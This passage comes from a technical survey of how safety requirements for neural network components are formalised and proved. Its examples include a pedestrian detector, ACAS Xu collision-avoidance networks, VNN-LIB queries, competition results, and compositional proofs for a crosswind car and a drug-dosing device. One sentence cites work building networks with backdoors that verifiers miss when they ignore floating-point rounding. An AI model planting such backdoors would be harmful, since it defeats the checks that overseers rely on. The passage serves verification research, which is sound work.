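Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement, but the fourth result does not meet the written target. The requirement allows 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, and the measured rate was 2.3%. The published results apply a limit of 3% instead.

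This fourth requirement also makes a good test of formalisation, because it concerns a short trace. For a sequence s of five consecutive images i₁ to i₅, the contract is:

A(s): for every k from 1 to 5, inODD(iₖ) and pedestrian(iₖ) and distance(iₖ) ≤ 80 m and timeToCollision(iₖ) < 4 s

G(s): the network draws no box in at most one of the five images

The requirement is then that at least 99% of the sequences that satisfy A also satisfy G.

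The numerical conditions are easy to formalise, because radar measures distance and relative speed, and dividing the first by the second gives the time to collision. But the conditions interact. A car approaching a standing pedestrian at 36 km/h is four seconds away at 40 metres, so at that speed the four-second limit reduces "within 80 metres" to "within 40". The image tests used a stationary car and selected images by distance alone, so their percentages apply to a different set of inputs from the one that A defines.

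The ordinary words in the guarantee cause more trouble. "Missed" means that the network drew no box at all. If it draws a box that overlaps too little with the person's true outline, the tests count it as a false positive, not a miss, although braking would be the right response. "Close to the road" has no stated distance. "Pedestrian" means one of eight upright figures from the simulator's catalogue, and "clear daytime weather" is a simulator setting. These words have exact values in the simulator because the software placed the figure and set the weather, but on a real road a person would have to label every image.

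The ODD also lets the component satisfy the contract without protecting anyone. A parent and child who cross together are two pedestrians, so A is false and the component may ignore both. It may also ignore someone who has fallen and is lying in the road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

Even inside the ODD, detecting a pedestrian does not always prevent a collision. In tests of 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK detected the pedestrian in the first possible image and braked every time, but two scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. In both collisions, the car met the top-level safety requirement, which is that it starts to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian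 is imminent.

### Why "heavy rain" has no definition in pixels

Meteorologists can define heavy rain in millimetres per hour, but there is no rule for identifying it from the brightness values in a camera image, just as there is none for identifying a pedestrian. A high-definition colour frame contains more than six million of these values. At the same rainfall, they change with the light, the camera's exposure, the speed of the car and the time since the wipers last swept. A dirty lens can produce similar values on a dry day. When the AMLAS example divides rain into "none", "low", "medium" and "high", a person or another instrument therefore has to assign the level.

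Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that uses an exact formula to add simulated fog of strength ε to an image and can prove that the classification stays correct up to a given strength. In their illustration, a stop-sign detector meets its requirement up to ε = 0.5. They would accept this as evidence of robustness if 0.5 exceeds the fog expected in normal operation. To make that comparison, someone has to convert ε into real visibility in metres and show that real fog changes images as the formula does, because the proof doesn't cover either step.

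### Perception contracts

Angello Astorga and co-authors introduced perception contracts in 2023 as a way to avoid defining the image at all. A perception contract limits the error of a component's output, given the true state of the vehicle. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a map M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of possible outputs. It has to meet two conditions:

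- Containment: for every state x in a safe region R and every environment e in a chosen set E′, the component's actual output h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Safety: if the vehicle is in R and its controller receives any output in M(x), the vehicle stays in R.

Suppose a camera estimates how far a car is from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimate. R contains all offsets of up to 0.5 metres, and M(x) contains all estimates within 0.2 metres of the true offset x. The next offset is x minus half the estimate, so it lies within 0.1 metres of x/2. This is at most 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 metres, so the car stays in R. By the same calculation, the car stays in R for any estimation error up to 0.5 metres.

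This gives engineers a requirement in metres. They only have to decide whether the estimate stays within 0.5 metres when it rains, and no longer which images show heavy rain. The 2026 paper reports that earlier work built such contracts from data for lane keeping and for automated landing, which is the subject of *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023). The 2026 paper also reports that the contracts support rigorous proofs, for example that a car stays in its lane.

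The proof applies only where the containment condition holds. A contract built from data has been checked only against a sample of images, so an unusual shadow may produce an error outside M(x). Someone also still has to describe E′, the environments in which containment holds, which again requires defining the weather. The car cannot check containment while it drives, because it does not know its true offset. It can only assume containment and infer a range for the offset from its estimate. If errors are at most 0.2 metres, for example, an estimate of 0.3 metres means that the true offset is between 0.1 and 0.5 metres.

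Perception contracts suit components that estimate a quantity with limited error. A pedestrian detector fits this form less easily because it sometimes misses a person completely. M(x) then has to include "no pedestrian" for states where someone is in the road, and a controller that relies on this output alone cannot be proved safe. Engineers would need a second sensor or a limit on consecutive misses.

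### Learned monitors of operating conditions

Another approach is to train a second model to recognise inputs that do not resemble the training data. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder distorts unfamiliar images more than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the input is unusual. SMIRK rejects a detection if the mean squared difference exceeds 0.004.

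The autoencoder achieved the team's main goal of stopping the car from braking for objects that are not people. In the independent image tests, it reduced false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23 and rejected all the cubes and pyramids that stood in for such objects. In simulated drives, the car never braked for a geometric shape.

The autoencoder also rejected real pedestrians. Misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972, which is why the result for five-image sequences fell below 99%. In the published breakdown, one figure, a male construction worker, accounts for about 2,550 of the 2,762 additional misses. This may be because the training images contained no construction worker, but he is still within the ODD. The autoencoder measures only how much an input differs from the training data, which does not establish whether the input is outside A. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it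 continues to reject it, so a single error can prevent braking for that person. The car nevertheless braked in all four driving scenarios with the construction worker.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background outweighed the difference between a person and a cone. The final version uses only the area around the detected object, so it loses much of the information about the weather. The team also switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

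The autoencoder also cannot reveal that fog has made the detector miss a pedestrian, because it runs only after the detector has found one. When the autoencoder rejects an input, SMIRK doesn't brake, because Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do almost nothing about sudden braking for no reason. In a car without a driver, a rejection would have to trigger some other safe response, such as slowing down.

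Parts of A can be checked without a learned monitor. A car can check its speed with the speedometer, the type of road with a map, and daylight with a clock and a light sensor. Of SMIRK's operating conditions, dirt on the camera and the number of people in the road are among the hardest to check.

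## Logical properties of a single neural network

When a network's inputs are measured quantities such as distances and speeds, engineers can write its guarantee as an exact formula relating its inputs to its outputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of prototype networks for this system, and researchers still test new verifiers on the same networks.

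### A collision-avoidance rule in symbols

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks that can replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, measured from the drone's own heading, in radians
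- ψ, the intruder's heading, measured from the drone's own heading, in radians
- v_own, the drone's speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second.

The network outputs five scores, one for each possible advisory: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. The best advisory also depends on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and on how soon the aircraft will lose vertical separation (nine values), so the developers trained one network for each of the 45 combinations.

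Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

∀ ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int: (1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ v_own ≥ 980 ∧ v_int ≥ 960) ⇒ y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

The sign ∧ means "and", y_COC is the score for "clear of conflict", and the other four scores are for the turns. The assumption A comes before the arrow, and the required behaviour G comes after it. Every term is a number that the network receives or produces, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

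The formula still covers fewer cases than the sentence. Katz and colleagues measure angles from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 covers intruders whose heading is within 2.4 degrees of head-on, but only on one side. It excludes an intruder with ψ = −3.12, which is also flying almost straight at the drone. At 980 and 960 feet per second, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. A turn of 3 degrees per second could hardly help by then. Property 3 is worth proving, but a safety case that relied on it would need other properties for greater distances.

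Engineers can also discover that they wrote the wrong requirement. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they tested violated it. The violations turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when that was a turn.

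### Searching for a counterexample

A verifier cannot try every input that meets A, because distances and angles vary continuously, so it searches for a counterexample, an input that meets A and violates G. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the claim as ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), where f is the network. The verifier looks for an x such that P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)), where ¬ means "not". If it finds one, the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on x. If it establishes that no such x exists, it has proved the claim. If it runs out of time, the claim remains unresolved.

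The verifier therefore receives the negation of the property. Here is the main part of such a query for property 3:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

; inputs that meet A
(assert (and (>= X[0] 1500.0) (<= X[0] 1800.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.06) (<= X[1] 0.06)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 3.10) (<= X[2] 3.141592)))
(assert (and (>= X[3] 980.0) (<= X[3] 1200.0)))
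(assert (and (>= X[4] 960.0) (<= X[4] 1200.0)))

; outputs that violate G
(assert (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])
             (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[0] Y[4])))
```

X[0] to X[4] are the five inputs in the order listed above, and Y[0] is the score for "clear of conflict". The last assertion is true when no other score is lower than Y[0], which is what property 3 forbids. The upper limits on heading and speed come from the ranges that Katz and colleagues use in other properties. A verifier returns "sat" (satisfiable) if some input makes all the assertions true and "unsat" if none does, so "unsat" proves the property.

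It is easy to make mistakes when negating a property by hand. Property 5, for example, requires "strong right" to have the lowest score, so four comparisons must all be true. The negation holds if any one of them fails, so its four conditions are joined by "or" instead of "and". An error in the input conditions can be worse. If someone swaps the two limits on distance, the distance must be both above 1,800 and below 1,500 feet, which is impossible. The verifier then returns "unsat" and the property appears to be proved, although the guarantee is vacuous. Engineers can catch this by deleting the output assertions and checking that the remaining query is satisfiable.

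A toy network shows how a search can cover infinitely many inputs. The nodes in the ACAS Xu networks add up their inputs with fixed weights and then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so the output is at most 2, but this bound is too weak to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the inputs into two cases. If x is 0 or more, the second term is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and the output is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

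Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them, like those of ACAS Xu, could in theory require 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. In practice, most splits can be avoided. Their program, Reluplex, split only when necessary, and its deepest chain of splits for property 3 averaged 22. The best current tools combine bounds and splits as in the toy example, but they use much tighter bounds and run on graphics processors.

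### From days to two minutes

In 2017, Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours altogether. It took more than two days to prove property 6 for a single network. It timed out on property 7, and on four of the 45 networks for property 1.

These times are now out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu property and a network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each pair. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

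The competition now covers far more than ACAS Xu. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems that year. In 2026, eleven teams competed on 30. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

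A proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. In the main track, the organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false "unsat" is much harder to detect. One set of problems therefore contains hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss, so that the organisers can tell when a tool wrongly reports "unsat".

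Some verifiers also produce a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a simpler program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a checker for certificates from the verifier Marabou. The checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. The competition does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues want it to eventually.

### The VNN-LIB query language

The query above is written in VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language. The network is in a separate file, in ONNX format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, May 2026) sets out the theory of the new version, which addresses four defects of version 1.0.

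- No formal syntax: nobody had defined exactly which queries were legal, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and comes with a ready-made parser.
- Limited expressivity: a query could describe only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, engineers had to merge them into one file, and the file they verified was then not the one they deployed. Version 2.0 allows several networks, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on values inside a network.
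- No type system: the writer could not specify whether a variable was, for example, a real number or a 32-bit floating-point number, although the answer can depend on it. Version 2.0 requires a type for every variable and forbids comparisons between different types.
- No semantics: no document defined the mathematical problem that a query stands for, so nobody could prove that a tool solved the right one. In version 2.0, every query has a precise meaning: given these networks, there is an input for which all the assertions are true. The verifier has to determine whether that statement is correct.

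The extra expressivity matters most for hyperproperties, which relate several runs. A query can now declare a second copy of a network with `equal-to` and give the copies different inputs, so that the verifier can search for a pair of runs that violates the property. A query can also use `isomorphic-to` to declare a network with the same structure but different weights. An engineer could use this to check that rounding the weights for a small chip changes no score by more than a stated amount. The verifier can reuse results about one network for the other, which it could not do with a merged file.

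The missing semantics was difficult to supply because the meaning of a query depends on the ONNX file, and ONNX itself has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, says only that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". ONNX also changes between releases.

Roy and colleagues solve this with what they call a network theory, a list of everything that VNN-LIB needs from a file format. The list includes the format's number types, its way of storing models and arrays of numbers, a way to refer to values inside a network, and rules for deciding whether a model fits a declaration. It also includes a function that maps each model to the mathematical function it computes. The definition of VNN-LIB refers only to this list, never directly to ONNX. If a future ONNX release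 adds a number type, someone has to update the network theory for ONNX, but the query language stays the same.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language in which a computer checks definitions and proofs. This enforces consistency between the syntax, types and semantics, and gives other researchers a basis for proving their tools correct. The Agda version does not define the semantics of ONNX, which are still missing. A working group formed in 2024 to define a part of ONNX for safety-related uses, but by 2026 it had announced no release date. Until it finishes, a VNN-LIB query is only as exact as the reader's knowledge of what the ONNX file computes.

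Tool developers have adopted the language quickly. Every set of problems in the main track of the 2026 competition included queries in version 2.0, although tools could use version 1.0 for constructs they did not support.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Many verifiers treat a network as a function over the real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Suppose that for some input, in real arithmetic, "clear of conflict" scores 0.00001 more than the best turn, so Property 3 is satisfied. If rounding lowers that score by 0.00002, the network on the drone will output "clear of conflict" instead of a turn.

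Rounding errors can be much larger when a network adds very large and very small numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues cite two demonstrations that this is a practical problem. Jia and Rinard developed a method that searches for floating-point counterexamples to proofs that assume real-number arithmetic. Zombori and co-authors built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

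The same mismatch affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking them, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the query exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with one fixed version of the ONNX software. If the output satisfied the query only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool received its points, but the counterexample did not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

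A VNN-LIB 2.0 query specifies which arithmetic to use. The type `real` in the query above explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, and a reader of the safety case can see that it did. With `float32`, the verifier may not ignore rounding, but the result still depends on the order of additions, which ONNX does not record.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by proving a stronger property. If they can show that rounding changes no score by more than δ, they can prove in real arithmetic that "clear of conflict" always scores more than 2δ above the best turn. Even if rounding lowered the first score by δ and raised the second by δ, property 3 would still be true of the deployed network.

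### Vehicle: specifications in physical units

The example query is also simplified in that it gives distances in feet, whereas developers commonly rescale a network's inputs before training. If they had divided all distances by 60,000, the limits in the query would have to be 0.025 and 0.03 instead of 1,500 and 1,800. A mistake in this conversion would produce a valid proof about the wrong distances, and it would be hard to spot from the numbers in the query.

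*Vehicle* (2024) identified this mismatch between meaningful quantities and the vectors that a network processes as the "embedding gap", and introduced a specification language to bridge it. Besides differences in units, the gap can involve which values are possible. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can only be "yes" or "no", which the network receives as 0 or 1. Restricting the verifier to these two values makes the search much slower, so engineers usually allow any value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample with an input of 0.97, which corresponds to nothing in the real world.

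In the Vehicle language, the user writes the conversion as part of the specification and states the property in physical units. Property 3 would look roughly like this:

```
@network
acas : Tensor Real [5] -> Tensor Real [5]

@property
property3 = forall x .
  headOn x => not (clearOfConflict (acas (normalise x)))
```

The user would define `headOn`, `normalise` and `clearOfConflict` elsewhere. `headOn` would be written in feet, radians and feet per second, `normalise` would perform the rescaling, and `clearOfConflict` would hold when the first score is the lowest. The specification states the property itself, using "forall", so the user no longer has to negate anything.

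The Vehicle compiler translates one specification into three forms:

- A training loss, which is a number that training tries to reduce. A common way to build one is to measure how far the network is from satisfying the property. If "clear of conflict" scores 10 in a head-on encounter and the best turn scores 12, the loss is 2. If "clear of conflict" scores 15, the loss is 0.
- Queries for a verifier, which check the trained network. A low training loss does not prove the property, because training only samples the inputs.
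- Code for a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Engineers can use it to prove that the whole system is safe if the network has the property.

The original version produced theorem-prover code only for Agda. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) added support for Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*.

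A single source for all three forms helps keep them consistent. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found discrepancies between the training objective and the property verified afterwards, even for simple robustness. They also compare Vehicle with CAISAR, a platform with its own specification language. CAISAR works with many more verifiers and can use several on one problem, but it does not handle the embedding gap. Vehicle does not resolve the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic.

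### Networks that are too large to verify

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The parameter count overstates what verifiers can do, because difficulty also depends on how many input values a property allows to change. The 18 problems for VGG16 range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Some other networks in the competition have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

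Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The competition's two vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Qwen3-235B, the language model in the Feynman experiment, has over three million times as many parameters. No exact method in the competition is close to being able to verify such a network.

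Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One set of competition problems uses image classifiers that Kaulen trained for this purpose on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. One of these networks classified 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35.5% stayed correct when each pixel value changed by any amount up to 8/255 of its range. Kaulen then selected 60 problems of varying difficulty from this network and five similar ones, including some that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The best tool in the competition solved 38 of the 60.

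### Properties that have no formula

A faster verifier would not help with the claim "if the image contains a pedestrian, the network detects one", because there is still no formula for whether an image contains a pedestrian. Realistic images have no mathematical definition either. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that engineers therefore usually approximate them with small regions around the images in a dataset.

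The competition's object-detection problems follow this approach. Each starts from an image in which the object is known, and requires that at least one of the network's boxes still identifies it after any small change to the pixels. This is a form of local robustness. It relies on a person or a dataset to identify the object in the original image, because there is no formula for doing so. A proof of this kind therefore covers slight variations of pedestrians whom someone has already labelled, but not new pedestrians.

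Another set of problems replaces the camera with a generator, a second network that produces a picture of the road from five numbers. One number is the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the other four control the surroundings. Engineers can then write a property over all five, for example that the distance estimated from the picture stays close to the distance given to the generator. The proof applies only to generated pictures, so someone still has to show that these include everything that matters on a real road, which is as hard to formalise as the original claim.

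Researchers have tried similar verification on text. In one benchmark, a language model converts sentences into vectors, and a small classifier must recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks the classifier on a box of vectors that contains many rewordings of the same question. The proof does not include the language model, so it does not cover a rewording whose vector falls outside the box.

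ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that neural networks are robust. A developer can follow the standard and cite it in a safety case instead of inventing a procedure. BSI's project page for the standard, *ISO/IEC NP 24029-2*, defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance "under any conditions". This definition is far broader than the small pixel changes covered by most proofs, so the developer still has to justify which changes the proof covers and why they are the important ones.

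### Proofs after retraining

A proof about a network applies only to the weights it was proved for, and retraining changes them. When Reluplex found that one ACAS Xu network violated property 8, Katz and colleagues expected the developers to fix it by retraining. The retrained network might satisfy property 8 but violate one of properties 1 to 4, which also apply to it, so someone would have to check all five again.

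Repeating the verification after each change takes little time for small networks. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query does not specify a particular network file, so engineers can run the same query on every new version. The 186 ACAS Xu problems have a time limit of 116 seconds each, so running them all takes at most six hours. A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan could therefore make a successful run a condition for releasing each version. With a large image network, the verifier might run out of time on a property of the new version that it had proved for the old one. The manufacturer would then have to release the new version without that proof or keep the old one in service.

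## Proving a system safe from a property of its network

Property 3 of ACAS Xu rules out one piece of bad advice at one moment. Proving it does not establish that two aircraft will not collide, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and on all the advice that follows. To show that they will not collide, engineers need a further proof about the system around the network.

### Two proofs joined by one property

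Daggitt and colleagues write such a system as W(S(N)). N is the network, S is the conventional software that calls it, and W is a mathematical model of the world in which the software acts. To prove that the whole system has a safety property Φ, they choose a property ψ of the network alone and prove two statements:

- The network proof: ψ(N)
- The system proof: ∀f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

The network proof shows that the trained network N has the property ψ, and a neural-network verifier can produce this proof automatically. The system proof, which people write in a theorem prover, shows that the whole system is safe with any function f that has ψ in the network's place. Since N has ψ, the two proofs together imply Φ(W(S(N))).

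This division suits what each tool can do. Verifiers can search through a network's cases, but they cannot reason about an unlimited number of steps. Theorem provers can reason about unlimited steps, but realistic networks are too large for them. Daggitt and colleagues report that earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside theorem provers supported only three kinds of operation, whereas the PyTorch format has 3,500.

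This approach also suits components that change. If a manufacturer retrains the network, or replaces it with a larger one or a conventional program, the verifier only has to check that the new component satisfies ψ, because the system proof does not depend on the component's internals.

The Vehicle software guards against skipping this check. It stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file, and *Vehicle* explains that a proof in the prover Agda fails if the file has changed since verification. The link to Rocq has the same protection, but the links to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra do not. All four provers accept the verifier's answer without checking it, so a false "unsat" would make the system theorem unreliable.

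The property ψ is sufficient for safety but not always necessary. A network can violate ψ on inputs that never occur in use, so failing to prove ψ for the network does not show that the system is dangerous.

### A car in a crosswind

Boyer, Green and Moore (1990), in *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program*, proved that a conventional program keeps a simulated vehicle within three units of its course in a changing crosswind. Daggitt and co-authors replaced the program with a neural network and made the position sensor inaccurate. The road is 6 units wide, so the car is on it as long as its position is between −3 and 3. At each step, the model computes:

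```
new wind speed = old wind speed + wind shift
new position   = old position + old velocity + new wind speed
new reading    = new position + sensor error
new velocity   = old velocity + N(new reading, old reading)
```

All speeds and positions are measured sideways, across the road. The wind shift is at most 1 in either direction, and the sensor error is at most 0.25.

Take three consecutive steps, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with positions y, velocities v, wind speeds w and readings s. The rule for positions gives

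y₁ = y₀ + v₀ + w₁

y₂ = y₁ + v₁ + w₂

Subtract the upper equation from the lower one. The velocity changed by N(s₁, s₀) and the wind speed by the latest wind shift, d₂, so

y₂ = 2y₁ − y₀ + N(s₁, s₀) + d₂

The network sees readings instead of true positions. If e₁ and e₀ are the sensor errors, then y₁ = s₁ − e₁ and y₀ = s₀ − e₀. Substituting these gives

y₂ = d₂ − 2e₁ + e₀ + [N(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀]

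The network controls only the expression in square brackets, and that expression is what ψ limits:

|s₁| ≤ 3.25 and |s₀| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |N(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25

The network's output must stay within 1.25 of the value given by a simple rule, the old reading minus twice the new one. If the old reading is 1 and the new one is 2, the rule gives −3, and the network may output anything between −4.25 and −1.75. This range leaves room for other aims, such as a smoother ride.

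The size of the next position is therefore less than

1 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3

so the car is still on the road. The sensor is off by at most 0.25, so the next reading is within 3.25. The two latest readings are then both in range, ψ applies again, and the position after that is also within 3. The argument can be repeated for any number of steps, which is a proof by induction that the car never leaves the road.

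In contract terms, the assumption A is that both readings are within 3.25. A safety case usually needs separate evidence that A holds in operation. Here the system proof provides that evidence, because a car that has stayed on the road so far produces readings that satisfy A at the next step.

The induction also needs a safe start. In Imandra's version of the original problem, the position, velocity and wind speed all begin at 0. If the first reading is also 0, the first wind shift moves the car by at most 1, and the next reading is within 1.25. Both readings are in range, so the induction can begin. Other starts can be unsafe. A car that begins in the centre with a sideways velocity of 5 is at least 4 units from the centre one step later. The network cannot prevent this, because its output first affects the position a step after that.

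The theorem is weaker than the original in one respect. Boyer, Green and Moore also proved that the vehicle returns to its course if the wind stays steady for at least four steps. The property ψ does not guarantee this. With a steady wind and a perfect sensor, the next position equals the expression in square brackets, so the car could wander within 1.25 units of the centre for ever.

The model also assumes a car more capable than any real one. The wind may become arbitrarily strong as long as it changes by at most 1 per step, and the car can always build up an equal velocity in the opposite direction. *Vehicle* calls the example a toy scenario.

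### A drug dose with a limit at every moment

The crosswind model checks the car's position once per step, but a drug's concentration changes continuously, so it could exceed a limit between checks. Daggitt and colleagues address this with a device that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic. Its network takes the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose.

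Their model treats the body as a single container of blood. A dose D adds the following concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D × k_a / (V × (k_a − k_e)) × (e^(−k_e t) − e^(−k_a t))

V is the volume of blood, k_a is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, and k_e is the rate at which it eliminates the drug. The concentration from one dose rises to a peak at time t* = ln(k_a / k_e) / (k_a − k_e) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum over all doses so far. The safety property Φ is that this total never exceeds a limit C_safe, however many doses are given.

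The device gives doses at regular intervals, and the proof requires these to be at least t*. Each earlier dose has then reached its peak before the next one, so its contribution can only fall. From that moment, the total cannot exceed the present concentration plus the peak of the new dose. This gives the network property ψ, where x stands for the five inputs:

present concentration + C(N(x), t*) ≤ C_safe

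The system proof is again by induction, this time on the number of doses. The published example uses k_a = 4.5, k_e = 3.5, V = 10 and a concentration limit of 30. With these values, a dose's contribution to the concentration peaks after about 0.25 time units, at about 0.0415 times the size of the dose. If the present concentration is 20, the network may give at most about 240 units.

The verifier, Marabou, cannot handle the exponentials in ψ. The specification therefore replaces them with fractions slightly above and below their true values, and the team proved in Rocq that the true values lie between these bounds. The whole Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. To show that a network can satisfy the specification, the team trained one with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes and verified it with Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover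 that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

Marabou's handling of strict inequalities forced a further change. In the version exported to Rocq, if the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network's dose only has to be below 0.001 units. A patient at exactly 30 could then exceed the limit by about 0.00004. This is medically insignificant, but it violates the exact inequality. A device that rounded such doses down to zero would prevent the violation.

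The medical assumptions matter more. The theorem takes k_a, k_e and V as known and constant, and it assumes that the device has the exact value of the concentration that the model predicts. If a patient eliminates the drug more slowly than k_e implies, the theorem does not apply. It also sets only an upper limit, so a network that gives every patient too little of the drug to treat an infection would still satisfy it.

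### Deriving the property from a control envelope

For the car and the dosing device, people had to work out ψ themselves. Differential dynamic logic offers a way to derive it. This is a logic for programs that combine ordinary computation with motion described by differential equations. Its central formula, [α]φ, means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. A typical safety claim is

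start ⇒ [(controller; physics)*] safe

The controller chooses an action, and the physics then runs for up to T seconds. The star means that these two steps repeat any number of times. The claim covers every number of repetitions, so it has no time limit.

The controller in such a formula need not be one particular program. It can be a control envelope, which lists the actions permitted in each state. Suppose a car is approaching a slower one, with a gap p and a closing speed u, and can brake at a rate B. It can still avoid a crash if p is at least u²/(2B), the distance it needs to brake. The envelope permits an acceleration a only if this will still be true after T seconds. The main condition is

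p − uT − aT²/2 > (u + aT)² / (2B)

With a gap of 12 metres, a closing speed of 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds, the car may hold its speed, because after T the gap will be 11 metres and the braking distance 10 metres. It may not accelerate at 5 m/s², because after T the gap would be 10.975 metres and the braking distance 11.025 metres.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from an envelope that someone has already proved safe. They then derive the network property in three steps:

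1. An existing method, ModelPlex, converts the envelope into a monitor formula, which is true of a state and an action if the envelope permits that action.
2. The safety proof supplies an invariant, a condition that stays true as long as the controller follows the envelope. For the car, it is that the gap is positive and at least the braking distance.
3. The network property is that in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action satisfies the monitor formula.

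A verifier then searches for a counterexample. If there is none, the network takes only actions that the envelope permits, so the envelope's safety proof applies to the network too. Daggitt and colleagues criticise this work for joining the network proof and the system proof by hand, on paper. In their own method, the theorem prover joins them.

The formulas usually contain squares and products, which most network verifiers do not accept. The team's tool, N³V, therefore encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the simplified problem to an ordinary verifier. N³V then checks any apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

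In one example with retraining, N³V found that a cruise-control network output an unsafe acceleration for about 3% of inputs, some of which led to crashes in simulation. The team trained the network further, starting 13% of the runs from the unsafe regions, and did not need to repeat its analysis of the car's physics. After two rounds, N³V proved the network safe for trips of any length, except at gaps below 0.08 combined with low relative speeds, where an emergency brake would have to take over.

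### Eight aircraft networks, six of them unsafe

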